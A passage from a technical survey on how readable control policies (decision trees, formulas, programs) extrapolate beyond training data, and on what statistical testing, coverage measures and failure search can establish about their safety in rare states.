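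Specialists have trouble with this too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations from a road-safety standard into STL. The researchers had backgrounds in logic, but they still relied on a program that generates example runs for a formula, which helped them revise early attempts until the formulas expressed what they meant. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user doesn't have to work with formulas at all. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and the program discards every candidate formula that disagrees with the labels. A simulated teacher supplied the labels in the paper's worked example, so it doesn't show how reliably people would label runs.

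## How readable policies behave outside their training conditions

A reader can work out what a readable policy will do in an untested state. Whether that action is good depends on how the policy extrapolates beyond its training data, and trees, formulas and programs extrapolate differently.

### What each form does without data

Suppose a car has to stop before an obstacle, and its brakes take 5 metres per second off its speed every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.1v² metres to stop. An engineer has data for speeds from 10 to 30 and fits two policies that choose how far from the obstacle to start braking:

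```
tree:      if v ≤ 20:   40 metres
           else:        90 metres

formula:   4v − 30 metres
```

Both policies stop the car in time at every speed in the data. At 40 metres per second, the car needs 160 metres to stop. The tree's last leaf covers every speed above 20 metres per second, so it starts braking 90 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at about 26 metres per second. The formula starts braking at 130 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. The formula also fails at low speeds. At 5 metres per second, it gives a braking distance of −10 metres, which is a point beyond the obstacle.

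The tree can only repeat actions it already uses, but a formula's output can grow without limit. The correct distance is 0.1v² at every speed for which the brakes work as assumed. Suppose the fit had instead produced 0.1v² − 0.01(v − 10)(v − 20)(v − 30). Between 10 and 30 metres per second, the error is less than 4 metres, but it reaches 60 metres at a speed of 40 and 600 metres at a speed of 60. A formula extrapolates well if its terms match the physics, but a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee that they do.

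The racing-car program described earlier, from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), sets the accelerator with a formula of this kind. The researchers proved that the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all readings in the normal range. One term in the formula is 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a faulty sensor's reading fell from 1 to 0, this term alone would be 48.79. The simulator cuts off commands at fixed limits, so the faulty reading would produce full throttle.

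A program usually ends in a default branch, which handles every state that meets no earlier test. Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of their lunar-lander program, in which the default is to do nothing and save fuel. Above a height of 0.6, the program tests only the falling speed, tilt and rotation. Suppose the craft is upright at a height of 1.2 and 0.8 of the way to the edge of the screen, sinking at 0.3 and drifting right at 1.0. None of these tests is met, so the program does nothing. The craft leaves the screen within half a second, which ends the run as a failure.

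An earlier branch can also catch a state it wasn't written for. The same program fires the main engine whenever the craft is above 0.6 and falling faster than 1.0, and this test comes before the one for tilt, so if the craft is upside down, the engine drives it towards the ground. A reader can find both problems without running the program, but only if they think to check for sideways drift or an inverted craft.

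The program had a higher success rate than a neural network (70% compared with 60%) but a lower average score (144 compared with 214). Abrupt failures may explain why its average was lower. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network handles unusual cases more smoothly, though they didn't test such cases separately.

Ahmed and colleagues told their language model that a crude program that never crashes is better than one that crashes on an unusual state. Their Pong program therefore holds the paddle still whenever it finds no ball. This keeps the controller running but hides the fact that nobody planned for the case. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), by contrast, the tree acts only if a trusted rule covers the situation. A rule becomes trusted once the tree's teacher, a language model, has confirmed it in more than one episode. The teacher handles all other cases, which makes gaps in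 the tree visible, although the teacher's answer may still be wrong.

### Agreement with the original network

Distilled policies have a further problem, because their training examples come from states that some policy visited. *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024) reports that the runs of a good network cover a very narrow region of the state space, sometimes too narrow for a tree to learn from. The tree's performance depends on a different set of states, as a formula in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) makes clear. In simplified notation:

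```
score lost = sum over s of  ρ_tree(s) × cost(s)
           = sum over s of  ρ_net(s) × [ρ_tree(s) / ρ_net(s)] × cost(s)
```

Here ρ_tree(s) and ρ_net(s) are how often the tree and the network reach state s, and cost(s) is how much worse the tree's action is there than the network's. Records of the network's runs can be used to estimate ρ_net, but not the ratio in brackets. The paper drops this ratio from its training objective because a tree with unlimited data and no size limit would visit practically the same states as the network. But a readable tree has a size limit. If it reaches a state that the network never reached, the records contain nothing about that state, and the second line no longer applies.

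In 2018, Verma and colleagues fitted programs only to the network's own laps, and twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks. When they added states that the candidate programs had reached, as VIPER does for trees, the search succeeded on both. The distillation method in *ORCAID* (2026) adds only the new states where its rules and the network disagree. These methods cover the readable policy's own mistakes, but not disturbances that never occur in training, such as a gust of wind.

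Engineers can also choose records from difficult situations. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* keeps only states in which at least one power line is above 85% of its limit. The network used 149 different actions in these states, but the tree can have at most 100 leaves, each with one action, so it omits at least 49 of them. Some of the omitted actions may be unimportant, since the method samples actions at random from the network's preferences.

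A high rate of agreement can hide such gaps. If one recorded state in 1,000 is unusual, a tree that is wrong in every unusual state can still agree with the network 99.9% of the time.

Even ordinary disagreements add up over a run. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that steer five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees, with about 1,800 decision nodes each, agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. A model checker put the trees' chance of a collision within 200 steps at 0.3%. The researchers then derived a worst-case limit for the networks:

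```
P(networks collide) ≤ P(trees collide) + steps × disagreement rate
                    = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021
                    ≈ 4.2
```

The trees and the networks behave identically until they first disagree, and each step adds at most a 2.1% chance of disagreement. These chances add up to a limit of 4.2, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the limit below the 1% collision rate that the specification allows, the trees would have to agree with the networks in about 99.9965% of states.

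Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of the runs. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing, and the drones started from the same kind of random positions as in training. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their results don't cover drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary.

A proof about a tree is certain to hold for the network only if both choose the same action in every state the proof covers, as in the exact conversions by Chang and colleagues. If the two might differ, engineers can install the verified tree as the controller, so that safety no longer depends on whether the tree matches the network.

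### Pruning and rare branches

Pruning makes a tree easier to read, and branches that seldom run are the obvious ones to remove. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* presents a method that runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. It accepts a cut if the average score stays high enough, and otherwise splits the batch in half and tries again. The researchers included the score check because some seldom-visited nodes are crucial.

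The check can protect a branch only if the evaluation runs include the states that branch handles. Suppose a branch of a cart-pole tree keeps the pole upright during a gust that occurs once in 10,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that the gust never occurs in 100 evaluation runs. The branch then has no visits, so it is among the first removed, and the average score doesn't change. Even with perfect measurement, the loss would be at most 500 points in 10,000 runs, or 0.05 points per run.

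The researchers didn't test their pruned trees in rare states, so this danger is inferred from how the method works. Their lunar-lander results do show that a small amount of extra pruning can affect performance. The average score was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. With 31 leaves, it fell to 168 and the standard deviation between runs rose from 91 to 157, although some of this may be noise.

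Removing a rare branch isn't always harmful. The branch may be based on only a few examples and be wrong, and pruning sometimes raised the score, possibly because the original tree had overfitted. But the average score can't show whether the method removed a faulty branch or a useful one.

Some forms of pruning are safer. The same paper merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its action in any state, so every proof about the original tree remains valid. *SOS* (2019) starts from a controller that lists all the safe actions in each state, and merges two leaves only if the result is still safe. For example, a leaf that allows braking or coasting and a leaf that allows only coasting can become one leaf that allows coasting.

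*dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes a method that prunes further and accepts a slightly worse controller. After each cut, a model checker calculates the controller's performance from a complete model of the system, and the total loss has to stay within a margin ε. This calculation includes rare states even if no simulated run would reach them, but it weights them by their probability, so pruning can still remove a branch that prevents a very rare failure.

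### The claim that programs generalise better

Since 2018, several groups have reported that programs work better than neural networks in conditions unlike those in training. Verma and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on one simulated race track and tested them on others. The program finished all four unfamiliar tracks, while the network crashed on all of them. The program also drove farther when the two sensors it depends on each failed half the time, covering 1,976 metres on the easier training track compared with the network's 21.

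Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) ran a larger follow-up, with less clear-cut results, in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on each of five tracks, with 25 training runs per track, and tested them on the other four. In 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, at least half of the programs completed a lap. The same was true of trees in 5 combinations and of networks in 2. For two of the five tracks, however, most of the networks trained on them hadn't learned to complete a lap there. Without the policies trained on those two tracks, the counts are 5 for programs, 3 for trees and 2 for networks, out of 12 combinations.

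Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalised because they drove more slowly. They changed the networks' reward, which in slightly rearranged form is:

```
reward = speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)
```

Here θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line, which is 1 at the edge. At β = 1, the original value, a car pointing along the track gets more reward for going faster anywhere on the track. At β = 0.5, this is true only in the half of the track closest to the centre line.

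The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages for the cautious networks include only those that had learned their training track, and show the share that finished the unfamiliar track.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
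| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

So a neural network can generalise in this simulator, and on Ruudskogen the cautious networks were faster than the program. However, they were harder to train. Only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the 100% figures are based on four networks. Rajabpour and colleagues also took the results for β = 1 from the 2018 study instead of retraining those networks, so other differences in the training setup may have contributed to the improvement.

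### Fewer inputs in the grid worlds

The second claim that Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined came from a 2021 study by Trivedi and colleagues, in which programs steered a robot called Karel through grid worlds. The policies learned on small maps of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, then attempted the same tasks on large maps of 100 by 100. The original networks received the whole map or used a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues instead trained a simple network on the local readings that the programs use, plus the robot's last action. Each table entry gives the score on small maps followed by the score on large ones, and a score of 1 is perfect.

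| Task | Programs | Network with whole map | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two others, while every policy failed on the large Harvester map. The network probably did well on those four tasks because it can receive at most 80 different inputs. Each input combines the network's last action, which has five possible values, with four yes-or-no readings of whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear and whether the current cell has a marker. A map of 100 by 100 cells is new, but most or all of the inputs it produces will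 have appeared on the small maps.

Leaving out inputs can therefore shrink the poorly covered region, but only if the missing inputs don't matter. The four readings can be identical whether the robot is going up or down the stairs, so without its last action as an input, the network couldn't distinguish the two.

### Where programs may still have an advantage

The parking task from the earlier state-machine example, which Inala and colleagues introduced in 2020, is less favourable to networks. The parked cars are 12 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tested each from 100 starting positions.

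| Result | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100, narrower gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The two kinds of policy have about the same average success on the narrower gaps. The last two rows matter more for safety, because an engineer would install only a policy that had passed every training case. Six networks and two state machines passed them all. None of those networks solved all the harder cases, but apparently both state machines did. This suggests that success in training better predicted success on the harder cases for the state machines, but two successes are very little evidence.

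Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a clearer advantage on tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues, which neural networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall isn't enough. A language model wrote a program that uses breadth-first search, which explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. The program solved every test maze of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a neural network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

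This comparison has the same flaw that the researchers found in earlier work. The printed program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the cells around it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network given the same information would fail. Breadth-first search still has an advantage for certification, because there is a short proof that it finds a shortest path on a map of any size, if a path exists. No such proof is available for a network that has only done well on many maps.

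Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write three programs to play the game Flappy Bird, then tested them under eight changes to conditions such as gravity, drag and the width of the gaps. All three programs survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the changes without adjustment. Refitting only the numbers in the programs restored full survival in three of the five failing cases, but it didn't help when gravity was reversed. The program they print stops flapping near the top of the screen so that the bird falls, and under reversed gravity this sends the bird into the ceiling. The researchers don't report how a network copes with the same changes, so the test doesn't show whether programs or networks generalise better.

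### How much the readable form contributes

No experiment has separately measured how much readable form contributes to generalisation, so any estimate of its share is a judgement. On the four grid-world tasks where any policy worked on large maps, fewer inputs and a simpler network account for the programs' whole advantage. In the racing simulator, a more cautious reward accounts for most of the programs' advantage. The 2019 results fit this explanation, since the programs were slower than the trees on all five training tracks but generalised better. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that programs better optimised for speed would also fail on new tracks, but they haven't tested this.

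The remaining evidence for readable form is the parking result, the 2018 test with faulty sensors, and tasks that a known algorithm solves. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 test with cautious networks. A short rule also helps indirectly because it has room for only a few inputs, but an engineer can get much of the same benefit by giving a network fewer inputs, as the simple Karel network shows.

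Even the successful tests give limited evidence of safety in rare states. A new race track or a larger grid mostly puts familiar situations in a new order, and the tables show only whether policies finished, not what they did in an emergency. A program that finishes an unfamiliar track may still respond wrongly to a burst tyre.

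## What testing can establish about rare states

The simplest way to learn how a policy performs in rare states is to run it many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, and the tester then has to work out how high the true failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a tester can reject every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The borderline value is:

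```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n              because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

By the statistical rule of three, if a policy completes 1,000 runs without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this confidence means only that a policy with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. It doesn't mean that the policy is 95% likely to be that safe.

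Observing a rare failure can take millions of random test runs. The cart-pole tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starts, a failure rate of p = 0.00000012. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.012%. A 95% chance of seeing one requires about 25 million runs, which would take a real cart more than three years without a break at four seconds per run.

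The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over all runs, and a rare region hardly affects this average. Suppose a strong gust hits the machine in 1 of 10,000 runs. A million runs without a failure bound the overall failure rate at 3 in a million, but only about 100 of those runs included a gust. The bound for runs with a gust is therefore 3 in 100, so the policy could fail in 3% of them and still have this record. If the machine then moves to a site where gusts occur in 1 of 100 runs, its overall failure rate could be 3 in 10,000, which is 100 times the original bound. For a region that no run has entered, the tests give no bound.

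### Very low failure rates

Aircraft require much longer tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, which is 1.1 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or 3.4 million years with one copy.

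There is a case for such targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years.

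Fast simulation greatly shortens testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. They dismissed this case because flight controllers need many inputs per second. But a policy of a few lines and the equations of a cart-pole both run very quickly, so König and colleagues could try 100 million starts.

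In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and accepted that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks each run detects every failure. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

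*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how an imperfect simulator limits the benefit of more runs. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 real traffic situations, which puts its true rate between 1.8% and 5.0%. After some improvement, its simulator passes a check that its estimates are within 2 percentage points of the real ones. The engineers then simulate 50,000 situations and find a simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing for the 2-point margin, the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%, so the simulated runs have hardly changed the upper limit.

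### What prior evidence adds

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have a proof, experience with similar machines or a design that they consider simple. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes a formula for combining such beliefs with test results. In its simplest form, the prior evidence counts as b hours of failure-free operation, and t₀ is the number of clean hours on test:

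```
P(no failure in the next t hours) = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)
```

With no prior evidence, b is zero, and 1,000 hours of testing without a failure give a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. For the same test to give a 50% chance of surviving another million hours, b has to be 999,000. The tester must then have believed almost the whole claim before the test, which supplies only a thousandth of the support for it.

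The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a more cautious method. It asks only for θ, the tester's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. It then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief, in which the rate is either exactly ε or just above the limit p that the tester wants to establish. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below p is

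```
θ / ( θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε)n) )
```

Human drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If p is that rate, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the target ε is a hundredth of p, 90% prior confidence that the policy meets the target reduces the distance to 69 million miles, while 10% confidence raises it to 476 million. Good prior evidence can therefore cut the testing by three quarters, but the required distance is still very large.

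The researchers also consider moving the car to a second city after 69 million clean miles in the first. If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, they need no further test miles there. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, they need 170 million. A small doubt about whether the new conditions resemble the old ones can require more testing than the original claim did.

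Readability could provide prior evidence if short policies had a record of being safe. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the argument that some designs are simple enough to trust on logical grounds alone. They treat it as a claim about a population, so it needs statistics on how often similar small programs turned out to be faultless. Nobody seems to have collected such statistics for readable control policies.

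### Guarantees from sampled runs

The rule of three applies to a policy that the engineer chose before the test. If the engineer tries many candidates on the same starting states and keeps one that never failed, the winner may have been lucky. With N candidates, the chance that any policy with a failure rate above p survives n runs is at most N(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

```
p ≈ (ln N + 3) / n
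```

This is a simple PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence, and "approximately" refers to the small failure rate that remains possible.

Small policies have an advantage here because there are fewer of them. The search through 16 million three-test trees in the first section has ln N ≈ 16.6, so a million runs without a failure bound the chosen tree's failure rate at about 20 in a million. A network with 10,000 numbers of 32 bits each has ln N ≈ 220,000, and a million such runs give a useless bound of about 20%. Sharper bounds for networks exist, but the engineer can also easily avoid the problem by testing the chosen policy on new starting states. The ordinary rule of three then applies to trees and networks alike.

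The scenario approach deals with designs that engineers fit to sampled cases. Suppose they record the braking distance a car needs in 1,000 sampled stops and program it to brake at the longest of these distances. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next stop needs more is at most 0.3%, as in the rule of three. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the general formula is

```
P(failure rate above p) ≤ sum for i = 0 to d − 1 of  C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ
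```

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For nine adjustable numbers and 1,000 cases, the bound rises to 1.4%. The formula requires a convex problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Choosing the thresholds of a decision tree usually isn't convex.

Conformal prediction gives a limit that the next run is unlikely to exceed, rather than a failure rate. A tester runs a pole-balancing policy 999 times and records the largest lean in each run. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest lean, so the chance that the new run exceeds the previous maximum is at most 1 in 1,000. This result holds for any policy and doesn't depend on knowing the equations of motion.

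All three methods assume that the machine in use will meet the same mix of conditions as the sampled runs. Their guarantees also cover only the average over that mix, so if gusts occur in 1 of 10,000 runs, a policy could fail in every gust and still meet the conformal limit. A tester can get a separate guarantee for gusts by using only the runs that had them, but when gusts are rare, there are few such runs.

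König and colleagues argue that dangerous machines need a formal proof and that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for them. But tests on the real machine don't depend on the equations, an advantage that König and colleagues don't consider. If the motor is weaker than the engineers think, clean runs on the real cart already reflect that.

### Coverage measures

Testers also measure how much of a program or state space their tests have reached. For a decision tree, leaf coverage is the share of leaves that at least one test has reached, and branch coverage is the share of yes and no branches that at least one test has taken. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same.

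The cart-pole tree pushes left if the angle is at most −0.014 or the angular speed is at most −0.201. Three starting states satisfy all of these measures:

| Angle | Angular speed | First condition | Second condition | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | True | False | Left | Recovers |
| 0 | −0.5 | False | True | Left | Recovers |
| 0.1 | 1 | False | False | Right | Recovers |

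The first and third rows differ only in the first condition, and the second and third only in the second condition. The tests cover every leaf, branch and condition, and all of them pass. But the leaf in the third row also handles the pole from the first section that leans just as far but rotates at 2 radians per second, and that pole falls. The tests can cover every leaf because the tree has only three, but each leaf contains infinitely many states.

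Combinatorial coverage measures which combinations of inputs the tests include, instead of which code they run. Dividing each of the four cart-pole variables into five ranges gives 625 combinations. Covering every pair of ranges takes only 25 well-chosen tests, because each test covers six pairs. These tests catch failures that depend on two variables, such as a large angle with fast rotation, but can miss a failure that also requires the cart to be near the end of its track.

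Other measures count how many small cells of the state space the runs have visited, or look for the largest gap between tested states. These measures show directly which regions are poorly covered, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten intervals per variable give 10,000 cells for cart-pole, which has four variables, and a trillion for a drone with 12. Many of these cells may also be physically unreachable.

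Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the cell borders are arbitrary, and that even 100% coverage can't be converted into a failure rate. Coverage is most useful when it is low, because an untested leaf is a clear gap, and a tester can read its conditions to find out which states would reach it.

### Searching for failures

A tester can search for failures instead of waiting for them. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure-probability estimation determines how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues cover methods for these tasks. Black-box methods need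 only the ability to run the system, so they work whether or not the policy is readable.

A falsifier often measures how close each run came to failing and changes the start or the disturbances to reduce this margin. This kind of search can miss a failure in a tree because the tree's action changes abruptly. In the faulty example tree from the section on proofs, runs fail if they start between 0.599 and 0.6. The margin shrinks as the start moves up towards 0.599, so the search moves towards the failures. If the faulty leaf had covered 0.55 to 0.551 instead, the search would probably have stepped over it and ended at 0.6, where the run would be safe.

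Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by training an opponent with reinforcement learning. At each step, the opponent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. It receives

```
each step:         log of the disturbance's probability
end of the run:    a bonus for a failure,
                   or a penalty that grows with the distance from one
```

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the opponent favors more probable failures. Suppose gusts follow a bell curve and the system fails once their sizes add up to four standard deviations. Four gusts of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one gust of four followed by three calm steps, so a tester who considers only the single large gust would miss the more likely failure. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied algorithms from the textbook to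 a similar problem, in which a series of observation errors misleads a controller meant to keep two aircraft from colliding.

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. The direct way to estimate the rate is to run the system under ordinary conditions and count failures, but *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes this as inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures. Estimating a failure rate p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p runs, which is more than 800 million for the cart-pole tree.

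Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the tests, the estimate is

```
failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over the n tests of  fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)
```

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A case that the tester makes 40 times as frequent counts only a fortieth as much, so the estimate is right on average.

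In the faulty example tree, starts are uniform between −0.2 and 0.6, and 1 in 800 fails. Suppose the tester draws half the starts from the whole range and half from between 0.59 and 0.6. About 5% of tests now fail, and counting each failure as 0.025 of a failure corrects for the oversampling and gives the correct rate of 1 in 800. Estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 1,900 tests instead of 80,000. The chance that 100 tests miss the fault falls from 88% to about 0.6%.

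However, the tester had to know where to look. If every test had started below 0.59, the estimate would have been zero no matter how many tests were run. Taking some starts from the whole range guards against this, but it finds an unsuspected failure no faster than ordinary testing. The method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model that predicts where failures lie, uses it to choose further tests, and updates it as results come in. This is worthwhile when each simulation takes a lot of computing time.

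### Finding and repairing faults in tree ensembles

*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2026) combines a directed search with automatic repair. Each policy consists of 20 trees, with up to five tests before a leaf, so it is too large to count as readable. Every leaf holds a score for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total score across all the trees.

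The search runs the policy from up to 10,000 starting states and steers chance events, such as skids on icy roads, towards failure. When a run fails, the program looks for the decision after which safety was no longer possible. The repair then takes the state where that decision was made and changes the scores in the leaves it reaches, one leaf per tree, by the smallest total amount that makes the policy choose a different action.

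The researchers compared this with a simpler repair that blocks the bad action only in the exact states where the search found it. The table shows the share of starting states from which each policy could fail. The search had not included any of these starting states.

| Task | Before repair | Exact states blocked | Leaf scores changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0% |
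| Following a car | 22.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Truck on a one-way road | 100% | 95.3% | 1.2% |
| Truck on a one-way icy road | 99.9% | 99.7% | 21.1% |
| Truck on a two-way icy road | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |

Blocking exact states had almost no effect, because a new run rarely passes through exactly the same state. Changing a leaf also affects similar states, which often had the same fault.

The verifier ran out of memory for the ball, the pendulum and the car, so the only evidence of their safety is 10,000 starts without a failure. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of starts could still be unsafe, which is 2,500 times the failure rate of the cart-pole tree.

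A search can also stop too early, as it did for the truck on the two-way icy road. When the search no longer found any faults, the policy could still fail from 29.3% of starts. A verifier then found a failing run, and further repairs led to a policy that the verifier could prove safe. The verifier improved the result only on this task, so the search alone was usually enough.

A repair can also make a policy worse at its task. In one block-stacking task, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repaired policy kept looping. Like the steel-rolling program that got stuck, it satisfied the safety rule without completing the task.

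### Whether a readable policy is easier to test

A tester who can read a policy knows where its action changes. The leaves of a tree divide the state space into groups, or strata, that the tester can sample separately. If leaf i accounts for a share wᵢ of the starts in ordinary use and a fraction θᵢ of those starts fail, then

```
overall failure rate = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Lθ_L
```

Suppose a tree has ten leaves, and one leaf handles 1 in 10,000 starts and fails in 1% of those starts. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary tests have a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the tester instead runs 1,000 tests in each leaf, the chance is more than 99.99%.

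Running the same number of tests on each leaf can also be a mistake. If one leaf handles 90% of starts and contains all the failures, and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary tests have a 63% chance of finding a failure. With 1,000 tests per leaf, the chance is only 11%, because most of the tests go to harmless leaves. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that neither method is always better for driving scenarios. The formula also needs the shares wᵢ, which are hardest to estimate for rare conditions. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, therefore treats both the failure rate in each driving condition and the frequency of the conditions as uncertain.

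Testers can also use a policy's thresholds to choose test values. Two tests on either side of 0.599 and one just below 0.6 would expose the fault in the example tree. In the best steel-rolling program, a real case, the jump that random tests missed occurs exactly at one of the program's conditions. A tester who had read this condition and tried values on both sides of it would have found the jump.

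No published experiment seems to have compared testing based on a tree's leaves and thresholds with testing that ignores them. Existing studies come close. König and colleagues used a tree's thresholds to find regions that might fail, but they used them to retrain the policy, not to plan tests. Cascioli and colleagues used the leaves for repairs, but they searched only by running the policy and observing the results.

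Thresholds probably help testers find mistakes in the rule itself, such as a wrong number or a gap between two conditions. They don't help much when the rule is sensible but the physics makes recovery impossible, as with the fast-rotating pole. Dividing the states by speed and angle is a better way to find the border between poles that recover and poles that fall, and it works just as well for a neural network.

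Trees may be most useful when testing follows a partial proof. Suppose a verifier has proved the policy safe from 99.9% of starts and returns the rest as a list of boxes. The tester needs to sample only those boxes. If 3,000 runs from them produce no failures, at most 0.1% of starts inside the boxes fail, and the overall failure rate is at most one in a million. Without the proof, supporting the same claim would take 3 million runs without a failure. But this overall bound is only as reliable as the equations behind the proof, even if all 3,000 tests take place on the real machine.

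## Gaps in recorded data and limits on where a policy may act

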